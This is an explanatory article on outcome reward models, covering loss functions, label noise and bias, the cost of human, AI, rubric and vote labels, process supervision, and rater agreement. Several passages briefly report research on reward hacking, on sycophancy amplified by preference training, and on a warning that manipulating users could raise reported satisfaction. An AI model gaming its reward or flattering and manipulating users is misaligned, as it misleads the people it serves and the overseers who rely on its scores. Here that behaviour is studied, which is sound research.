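# Outcome reward models and their cheap sources of training labels: human preferences, GPT-4 comparisons, rubric scores and upvotes

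## What an outcome reward model is and how it learns from labels

An outcome reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a request to a language model and the finished answer, then returns one number meant to represent the answer's quality. Developers use this score to choose among several answers or to train the language model to give answers that score higher. Developers of chat assistants in particular need such a model because many requests, such as those for a summary, advice or a cover letter, have no answer key.

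A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text, called the response. The language model that developers want to improve or steer is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. Here the action is writing a response and the reward model supplies the reward, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its original version. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that does not change the policy. It draws n responses to one prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score.

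The reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. A language model turns text into internal vectors, one for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and its final layer converts them into predictions of the next token. For a reward model, as Lambert explains in the online textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, developers attach a small linear "head" that converts the last token's vector into a single number. They then train the model on labelled responses, usually for only one pass through the data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

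### Two meanings of the term

The narrow meaning of "outcome reward model" comes from work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a language model on the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict those marks. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. A known flaw in the marking was that it counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

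A year later, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) named this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained an ORM on harder competition problems and used its prediction at the final token as the score for the whole solution.

Later writers define the term either narrowly or broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrow definition, a model that predicts the probability that a response ends in a correct answer. Another survey, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), includes any model that evaluates an output as a single unit. This covers preference models, which learn from people's choices between two responses and may be trained without any answers marked as correct. Lambert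 is stricter than most. If developers train a model to score a correct solution higher than an incorrect one, he calls the result "technically not an ORM", because the training compares two responses and does not predict an outcome for each.

From here on, "outcome reward model" is used in the broad sense of any reward model trained on judgements of the finished response as a whole. Most cheap labels are judgements of this kind. For example, an upvote on a forum answer applies to the whole answer, though it seldom guarantees that the answer is right.

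Under either meaning, an outcome reward model differs from a process reward model, which learns from a label on each step of the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then marked every step before it correct and every step from the mistake onward incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such labels across 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%. Step labels are expensive because they need a person who can follow the argument.

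The benefit of the extra detail in process labels is less certain than the extra effort of collecting them. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers when each type of reward model picked among samples from the same fine-tuned policy. The error rate was 14.8% with outcome labels and 14.1% with process labels. Oddly, the outcome-trained model's predictions agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on, though they warn that this may be specific to the dataset. Lightman and colleagues found a clear gap on harder questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams. When the reward models picked the best of 100 solutions, the process model was correct on 72.9% of questions and the outcome model on 63.8%, compared with 61.3% for a simple majority vote among the solutions.

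The two training sets behind that gap were very different, so the same team ran a more controlled comparison on small models, using their large process model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels still gave better results, but outcome labels from the large model also worked better than outcome labels from checking the final answer, apparently because the large model caught solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Some of the weakness of outcome reward models in mathematics therefore comes from labelling by the final answer alone, and judging the whole response more accurately reduces it.

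### Three kinds of label, three losses

A loss is a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit a label. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The formula depends on the form of the label.

The commonest label is a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The usual loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

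P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the response labeled as chosen. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives A a probability of 0.69. If A is the chosen response, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training pushes the scores further apart. If B is the chosen response, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards each other much harder than it would have pushed them apart.

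Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss do not change. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to another score. Since both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. This is harmless for best-of-n sampling, which only compares responses to one prompt, but a higher score on one prompt than on another may not reflect a difference in quality.

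Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, uses the Bradley-Terry ranking formula in the traditional way, with many comparisons for each competitor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, over 26,000 for each. In reward-model training, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which gives very little information about it. The method still works because the network scores a response from its features, and thousands of other comparisons involve the same features. Any feature that goes along with being chosen can therefore gain weight, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

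The second kind of label is a yes or no on a single response, such as correct or incorrect, or thumbs up or thumbs down. The loss for these labels is binary cross-entropy. The same S-shaped function converts the response's score into a probability of "yes", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. A score of 1.2 becomes 0.77, so the loss is 0.26 if the response was correct and 1.46 if it was not. Training doesn't require a second response for comparison, and a score of zero now means even odds. Narrow outcome reward models for mathematics use this loss, commonly with the solution's label copied onto every token, so that the model estimates at each token whether the solution will be correct.

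The third kind of label is a grade, such as a rating from 1 to 5. A model can learn from grades directly by regression, where the loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the grade. A score of 3.2 for a response graded 4 gives a loss of 0.64. The model learns to score on the grader's scale, but if a strict grader gives a response 3 and a lenient grader gives it 4, the two grades train the model toward different scores. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to turn the grades into preference pairs and ignore how far apart the grades are.

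Meta tried to keep that size when training its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss. If the chosen response has a grade of 5 and the rejected one a grade of 2, the margin is 3. With this margin, the loss for the earlier example's scores of 1.2 and 0.4 rises from 0.37 to 2.31, and the model has to produce a much wider gap to reduce it. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

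Whatever the loss, researchers usually evaluate a trained reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs held out from training in which it scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gets 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. Pairwise accuracy is also calculated as if the held-out labels were all correct.

### Label noise and label bias

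Random errors in the labels, called label noise, are unrelated to what the responses contain and tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but errors that consistently favor one kind of response, called label bias, do not.

When labels for the same pair of responses disagree and a share q of them favours response A, the average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals q. The fitted score gap is then ln(q / (1 − q)). If careful raters truly prefer A 90% of the time, clean labels give a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. Flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves A with 80% of its original 90% and adds 20% of the other response's 10%, for a total of 74%. The gap falls to 1.05, less than half its original size. A still scores higher, as it would at any random flip rate below one half.

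For many purposes, such as best-of-n sampling, a reward model only needs to rank responses in the right order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learned reward ranks all responses in the true order, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy will improve on that policy, as measured by the true reward. The proof doesn't guarantee a large improvement, and if the learned reward shrinks the gaps between responses, the same penalty keeps the policy closer to where it started.

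The arithmetic assumes that the model fits the label frequencies exactly, which no model trained on one label per pair can do. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preference pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. Swapping 10% of labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy was at chance, but the scores had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random noise, and to 0.757 with 50%. But 50%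 noise in that experiment meant that half of the labels were arbitrary and the other half stayed intact, whereas swapping half of all labels leaves nothing to learn from.

From the start, bias behaves differently from noise. Suppose careful raters would pick a short, accurate answer over a long, padded one 60% of the time, but in 30% of comparisons the rater is tired and doesn't read the answers. The tired raters' labels are noise if they choose at random, and biased if they always choose the longer answer.

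| How the tired 30% decide | Labels for the short answer | Fitted score gap | Short answer wins a majority of 101 labels | ... of 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is tired | 60% | +0.41 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| By coin toss | 57% | +0.28 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| By length | 42% | −0.32 | 5% | under 0.1% |

The last two rows have the same proportion of careless raters. More labels bring the majority closer to the careful verdict when the careless raters flip a coin, but they make the wrong answer more certain when those raters judge by length, because that habit has reversed the order.

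Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) generalize this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose chance of picking a response has shifted by δ, the observed rate moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. (In the table, f is 0.3 and δ is −0.6, which lowers the rate from 60% to 42%.) The paper is about strain on annotators, whose effect is still an untested hypothesis, but the formula holds for any habit that raters share. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, they supply about as much evidence as 48 independent raters would. This correlation makes a bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

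This weakness comes from the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. According to Sun and colleagues, the model assumes that each response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal error to it, and that the difference between the errors on two responses follows a bell-like curve centred on zero. The model therefore allows for personal tastes that scatter around zero, but a taste that most annotators share shifts the centre of the curve, and the fitted scores count that taste as utility.

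Public training data show leanings of this kind. Longer responses are chosen more often than rejected, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this imbalance as the reason reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair contained technical jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. But when the team rewrote responses to add jargon and little else, reward models trained on that collection disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs. This does not prove that the lean in the labels caused the whole error, but it is what one would expect if the models had learned a weak pattern in the data as a general rule.

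A reward model can learn a bias towards agreeing with the user in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour responses that endorse the user's stated view, the learned reward is higher for those responses too, and that this effect comes only from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Attempts to remove a bias can also overcorrect. In tests on school mathematics that hold correctness fixed, *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model scores wordy answers higher, while some state-of-the-art ones penalise them.

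Some one-sided errors are easy to deal with. Nishimori and colleagues show that when an annotator tends to pick the response on the left, the resulting errors reduce to random noise, because swapping the two responses reverses the label and leaves the score gap the same size. This reduction requires the error to depend on position, so it doesn't work for a bias toward long responses, which stay long when they are swapped.

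Methods built for random label noise can fail when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared several versions of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to response length, a version designed to handle label noise did worse than the standard one.

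Real labeling errors seldom fit either textbook case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noisy labels are pervasive in public preference datasets regardless of who annotated them, and notes that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. This matters because when Wu swapped 30% of labels, all among the closest pairs, the signal nearly vanished, while the same number of swaps among the clearest pairs left it largely intact.

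The training formulas do not record where a label came from. The Bradley-Terry loss takes two scores and a mark for the chosen response, cross-entropy takes a score and a yes or no, and regression takes a score and a grade. The same code will fit a reward model to labels from paid raters, GPT-4, a rubric or forum votes, and the scores will reproduce whatever made one response more likely than another to receive the favourable label.

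## Why cheap labels made these models popular

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a language model on examples of good answers, and a person has to write each one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

The case for cheap reward models applies this idea to judgements that cost almost nothing. It has four premises: a reward model needs only rankings or grades of finished responses, many existing processes already produce these, errors in the labels cancel out as more are collected, and the learned score is also valid for responses that nobody has labelled. If all four hold, a developer can collect imperfect labels once and then score as many new responses as training requires.

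### Where the premises are contested

A ranking or a grade is enough to train a reward model, since the loss formulas take no other kind of label, but there is disagreement over how much a model can learn from one. Lightman and colleagues point out that most model-written solutions to hard problems contain an error, so marking one more of them wrong adds little information. The reward model has to infer where the solution failed. This is even harder outside mathematics, because a thumbs-down on a long report could refer to a false statistic, a rude sentence or the length.

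Ready-made judgements exist in bulk. Mathematics problems come with answer keys, forums collect votes, chatbots have thumbs-up buttons, and a language model can compare any two texts on request. But these judgements may have little to do with quality. A forum vote shows that someone who happened to see an answer liked it enough to click, and a user who gives a medical answer a thumbs-up has probably not checked it.

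Only random errors cancel out, so the dispute over the third premise is about how much of each source's error is shared across its labels. The largest collections may be the most vulnerable to shared error, because one language model labelling a million pairs repeats the same biases throughout, whereas a thousand raters differ from each other in at least some respects.

The learned score has to work on new responses because training keeps producing them. A reward model normally learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, its responses look less and less like those examples. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model as becoming "stale". Developers can collect fresh labels and retrain it, but that takes time and reduces the saving from cheap labels. Training also favours whatever raises the score, so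 the new responses are likely to include many that the reward model overrates.

### What a label costs

The best-known price comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested labels from a language model as a replacement for human ones. They estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human rater, at 2023 prices. The AI estimate covers two passes with the summaries in opposite orders, because the order can sway the model. For each pass, they assumed a prompt of 830 tokens and a written rationale of 61 tokens, at GPT-4's respective rates of $0.03 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. For the human estimate, they assumed that the rater read 304 words, at about $0.11 per 50 words on Google Cloud's labelling service.

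At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $6,000 with GPT-4 or $67,000 with human annotators. Both figures are estimates, because the team used Google's PaLM 2 for its AI labels and took its human labels from existing datasets. The team notes that it left out the costs of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling, and the difference between experts and crowd workers. The human estimate covers one reading of each pair, so having three people judge each pair would triple it.

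The cost gap is much larger in *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a Tencent paper that used Chinese and English prompts. Each prompt had nine responses, which makes 36 possible pairs. GPT-3.5 labelled a whole prompt for ¥0.32, or ¥0.35 with extra steps to check answers. Human labelling cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators for each pair, and the paper gives a total of approximately ¥150 per prompt. But 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥226.8, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Human labels therefore cost about 470 or 710 times as much as the basic AI labels, depending on which total is right.

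The AI labels were also poor. When human evaluators checked a sample, leaving out ties, they agreed with only 58.6% of the basic GPT-3.5 labels. GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-styled responses even when correctness should have determined the score, and buying more labels would not correct that bias. If the errors had been random, a developer could have measured an average preference as precisely as with error-free labels by buying roughly 34 times as many, which would still have been cheap at ¥0.32 per prompt.

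By 2026 the price of an AI judgement depended mostly on the choice of model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of grading responses to HealthBench, a set of medical requests, each with a list of weighted criteria. Grading 1,000 responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $99.70 with GPT-5.5, but only $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B, two open-weight models that anyone can download. The two expensive models checked one criterion per call and the open-weight models up to three, but this explains little of the gap, because Claude used about four times as many tokens as Gemma and cost 296 times as much. Grading 96,000 responses would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma.

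The cheap grader was not much worse for training. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of graders, and those trained with Gemma 4 26B finished on average one point out of 100 behind the best result in the pool. Frontier models did the final scoring, so the scores would not reveal a bias they shared with Gemma, and the team never trained a model with the most expensive judges to see whether the results would improve. Some cheap graders made models worse. When Qwen3 8B graded its own responses during training, it ended up below its untrained starting point, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of the frontier models.

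These prices are for labels made by machines. The $0.67 price for a human label is from 2023 and covers ordinary classification work, so it is a poor guide to what a doctor would charge to grade the same medical answers.

Speed matters as well as price per label. A judge has to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a reward model that outputs a single number only has to read the response. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* made this point in 2024, when such reward models were also better than prompted language models at picking the preferred response. The delay matters most when a judge has to grade every response during training. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to carry out tasks with tools, identifies this kind of grading as a primary bottleneck. Training a reward model on the judge's labels avoids the delay, but this only works if the reward model also scores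 new responses accurately.

The table sets out the main sources of whole-response labels, with the prices given above where there are any.

| Source | Who judges | Event recorded | Cost of a label | What limits volume | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A program | The final answer matches | Almost nothing once the key exists | Tasks with a checkable answer | Right answers reached by bad reasoning |
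| Paid raters | Crowd workers or experts | A choice between responses, or a grade | $0.67 per comparison (2023 list price) | Budget and recruitment | Haste, gaps in expertise, shared tastes |
| AI comparison | A language model | The response the model names as better | $0.06 per comparison (GPT-4, 2023 prices) | Computing budget | Style, detail and order of presentation |
| Written rubric | Usually a language model | The criteria that a response meets | $0.0001 to $0.13 per response (2026), plus writing the rubric | Supply of good rubrics | Whatever the criteria leave out |
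| Forum votes | Readers who choose to vote | Upvotes minus downvotes | Nothing extra | Site traffic | Timing, visibility and popularity |
| Chatbot reactions | The user who asked | A thumb or an emoji | Nothing extra | How many users click | Agreeable or pleasing answers |

### The comparison with step labels

Labelling outcomes can be far cheaper than labelling each step of the reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, one correct answer per question is enough to mark any number of sampled solutions. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) counts 7,473 labels for training a model this way, one per question, and 2,619,923 for labelling every step of the same solutions, about 350 times as many.

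Collecting step labels from people takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues gathered 1,085,590 of them on 101,599 solutions, then discarded about a quarter, including labels used for quality control. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and the team removed those whose work later got worse. To make better use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly. In a simulation with smaller models, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. A program labelled the outcome model's training set, which was about ten times larger than the set labelled by people.

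That saving depends on having an answer key. Without one, the same team argues, deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake, which is what most of their step labellers were doing anyway. The same problem arises outside mathematics. Someone has to check the steps of a legal memo to judge it carefully, so a careful verdict may cost nearly as much as labelling the steps. Cheap verdicts were probably given without checking them.

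Uesato and colleagues tested whether more detailed supervision improves performance on GSM8K. They trained one policy using only whether its final answers were right, which takes one to four tokens of human input per question. They trained another to imitate full solutions written by people, which takes hundreds. The two policies had similar final-answer error. When each took a majority vote over its samples, the error was 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. When an outcome reward model helped to choose, it was 16.6% and 14.8%.

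The methods differed much more in the reasoning behind their correct answers. The best policy that learned directly from final answers, without first imitating human solutions, made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Both are rough estimates from 200 problems per model. The first ranges from 2.1% if both raters had to mark an error to 22.8% if one was enough, and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%.

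The abstract gives a different pair of numbers, a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. This compares PaLM, an earlier Google model prompted with a few examples, with the team's own best policy, which first imitated human solutions and then trained against an *outcome* reward model. The fall is easy to mistake for the effect of process supervision.

When the team trained the policy that had learned from final answers alone against an outcome reward model instead of the raw answer check, its reasoning errors also fell, from 12.4% to 5.5%. This fits the team's finding that outcome-trained reward models learn to recognise sound steps. It is the best evidence here that models can learn more from cheap labels than the labels record, but mathematics is a favourable case because bad steps seldom lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that in other settings, manipulating a user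 might well raise reported satisfaction.

Lightman and colleagues, who got better results with process supervision, say scale explains why it nearly tied with outcome supervision on final answers in GSM8K. In their data, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

Defenders of process reward models also reply that people no longer need to write the step labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) and similar methods have a language model complete a partial solution several times and count how many completions reach the known answer. If none do, the partial solution probably contains a mistake. Checking every step this way is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses binary search. It tests the midpoint of a wrong solution, picks the half that should contain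 the first error, and repeats. With eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128. The method produced 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

Automatic step labels also contain errors, since a completion can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by luck. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared sources of training labels using ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, labels from a language-model judge came next, and labels from sampled completions did worst despite being the most numerous. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts or rejects it. In one example, the mathematics was sound, but the translation named a theorem in a form that the installed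 library did not accept, so the step was labeled an error.

Most of these methods also need a known answer or a formal proof, so they are cheap for the same tasks where outcome labels are already cheap. For open-ended requests, *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores many whole responses with existing outcome reward models, merges the sentences that responses share, and gives each shared sentence the average score of the responses that contain it. Errors in the outcome models' scores therefore carry over into the step labels.

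### What developers use in 2026

Automatic checks have replaced reward models in much of the training where a program can verify the answer. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes training on checkable tasks as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, followed by a separate stage for human preferences. Checks by fixed rules are inexpensive and easy to interpret, and according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they are also less open to reward hacking. But they can be too rigid. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports an average gain of 2.0% on science and mathematics from replacing a simple answer-matcher with a model that checks answers.

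For requests with no checkable answer, several developers have moved from reward models that output only a number to generative reward models, which write an analysis before they give a score or a preference. The recipes differ in how far they go:

- *GLM-5* (2026) still lists outcome reward models as one of three reward sources, with fixed rules and generative reward models as the others. It describes the generative kind as harder to exploit but higher in variance.
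- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the single-number reward model altogether. The policy itself grades responses with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging as well as its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.
- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model that NVIDIA trained on human preference labels, votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data.
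- *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference, using a generative reward model.

Preference labels have therefore outlasted the single-number design that made them popular. NVIDIA was still collecting new ones for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where it also penalised long reasoning in the reward model to speed up training. A generative reward model trained on such labels is still an outcome reward model in the broad sense, and it has the familiar weakness that it can pick the better response for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) objects that this kind of training usually rewards the correct verdict on the assumption that a sound critique will follow.

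Direct preference optimisation saves computation and engineering work but still needs preference pairs. In mid-2024, Interconnects called it the last major breakthrough for openly developed models, yet in its own tests on a 13-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning with a reward model scored 1.2 points higher on the same data. Zhang and colleagues note that versions of direct preference optimisation that keep training on fresh responses still use a reward model to rank them.

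Some of the human effort has moved from judging responses to writing tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage, and tests five sets of expert-built tasks from the data company Surge AI. Training on the software set alone raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. An expert-built task costs more than a preference label, but a program or judge can then grade any number of attempts at it.

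## Choices made by paid raters and volunteers

A human preference label records that a person, following certain instructions and with limited time, picked one of two responses. It does not establish that the response was correct or that it suited the person who asked, who in many projects is not the rater. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to compare responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the team warns that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misread what the customer wanted.

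Often neither of the two responses a rater compares is objectively the right choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report significant disagreement even between raters who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent. The disagreement is worst when the two responses are similar, as they often are when one model wrote both.

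### From prompt to preference pair

Datasets of human judgments differ in where their prompts come from. For HH-RLHF, a collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with a language model, write their own requests and judge the answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second collection in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The team removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because their raters lacked the expertise to judge the answers, then sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics.

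Next, language models write the responses, although people wrote 5.9% of those in HelpSteer2. The two responses in a HelpSteer2 pair always came from different sources, while in HH-RLHF both could come from the same model.

Instructions to raters vary widely. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful and asked them to check specific claims, but the researchers did not expect much checking. Workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the *more* harmful response.

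NVIDIA gave raters stricter instructions for a later set of comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, list the priorities in order: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting, then clarity. Raters had to search the internet when unsure of a fact and choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts Anthropic's eight-point scale, which forces raters to choose, with Chatbot Arena, which lets them declare a tie. Anthropic discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the team shuffled these pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. The team prevented this overfitting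 by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

Quality checks come before, during and after the rating. For *HelpSteer*, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had candidates pass preliminary assignments and take a course that ended with a test on 35 responses. HelpSteer2 used more raters per response, with three people rating each one and two more joining if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. NVIDIA and its contractor eventually excluded about half of all the ratings. Discarding ratings makes each remaining label more expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says buyers throw out much of the first batches.

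Finally, the developer combines several judgements into one training pair. In HelpSteer2-Preference, judgements run from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the pair if they were more than two points apart. For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which are four points apart, so NVIDIA would drop the pair. It also dropped pairs whose remaining judgements had an average that rounded to zero. Judgements of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so it would drop that pair even though two of the three raters preferred the same response. These rules left 7,118 pairs.

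*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's third collection, for which the company hired people with relevant degrees for science, software engineers for code and fluent speakers for 13 languages. The table compares these collections with Arena, whose volunteers ask their own questions and vote without training.

| Collection | Who judges | Who wrote the prompts | Size | Checks on raters |
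|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | US crowdworkers | The raters | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Spot checks of their writing |
| HelpSteer (2023) | About 200 US contractors | The contractor firm, and templates | 37,120 rated responses | Course, test and reviews |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 US contractors | Mostly ChatGPT users | 21,362 rated responses | At least three raters per response, and reviews |
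| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions | Chatbot users | 40,476 comparisons | Specialist entry requirements, three to five raters per pair |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | The voters | 1.7 million votes in the count given earlier | No training or screening |

Anthropic reviewed its workforce and found that roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data in HH-RLHF, so the dataset had fewer independent judges than its size suggests. It has still been influential. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, calls it the first open dataset to set out the "helpful" and "harmless" goals that Google and Meta later used in training Gemini and Llama 2.

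Volunteers also choose which tasks to do. The HelpSteer team found that models trained on Open Assistant, a collection built by volunteers, did poorly at summarising and rewriting. The team suspected that volunteers had avoided prompts with long documents attached.

### Rater agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

Two people who compare the same responses agree about three times in four. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports 72% agreement between raters on summaries. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% after discussing the comparisons. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

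Agreement rates between raters limit a reward model's measured accuracy. If each rater independently picks the more popular response with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% gives p = 0.84. Even a perfect reward model, one that always picked the more popular response, would match a single rater's label only 84% of the time.

That figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They still agree 72.6% of the time, but the perfect model also scores only 72.6%, because it can't predict random choices. For any other mix of easy and hard pairs, its score falls between these two figures.

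OpenAI's reward models scored 72.4% on labels from raters whose other labels they had trained on, and 69.6% on labels from new raters. Those scores may be close to the highest achievable, though combining several raters' labels raises that limit. In the summary data, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A reward model can average out errors in a similar way. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' labels.

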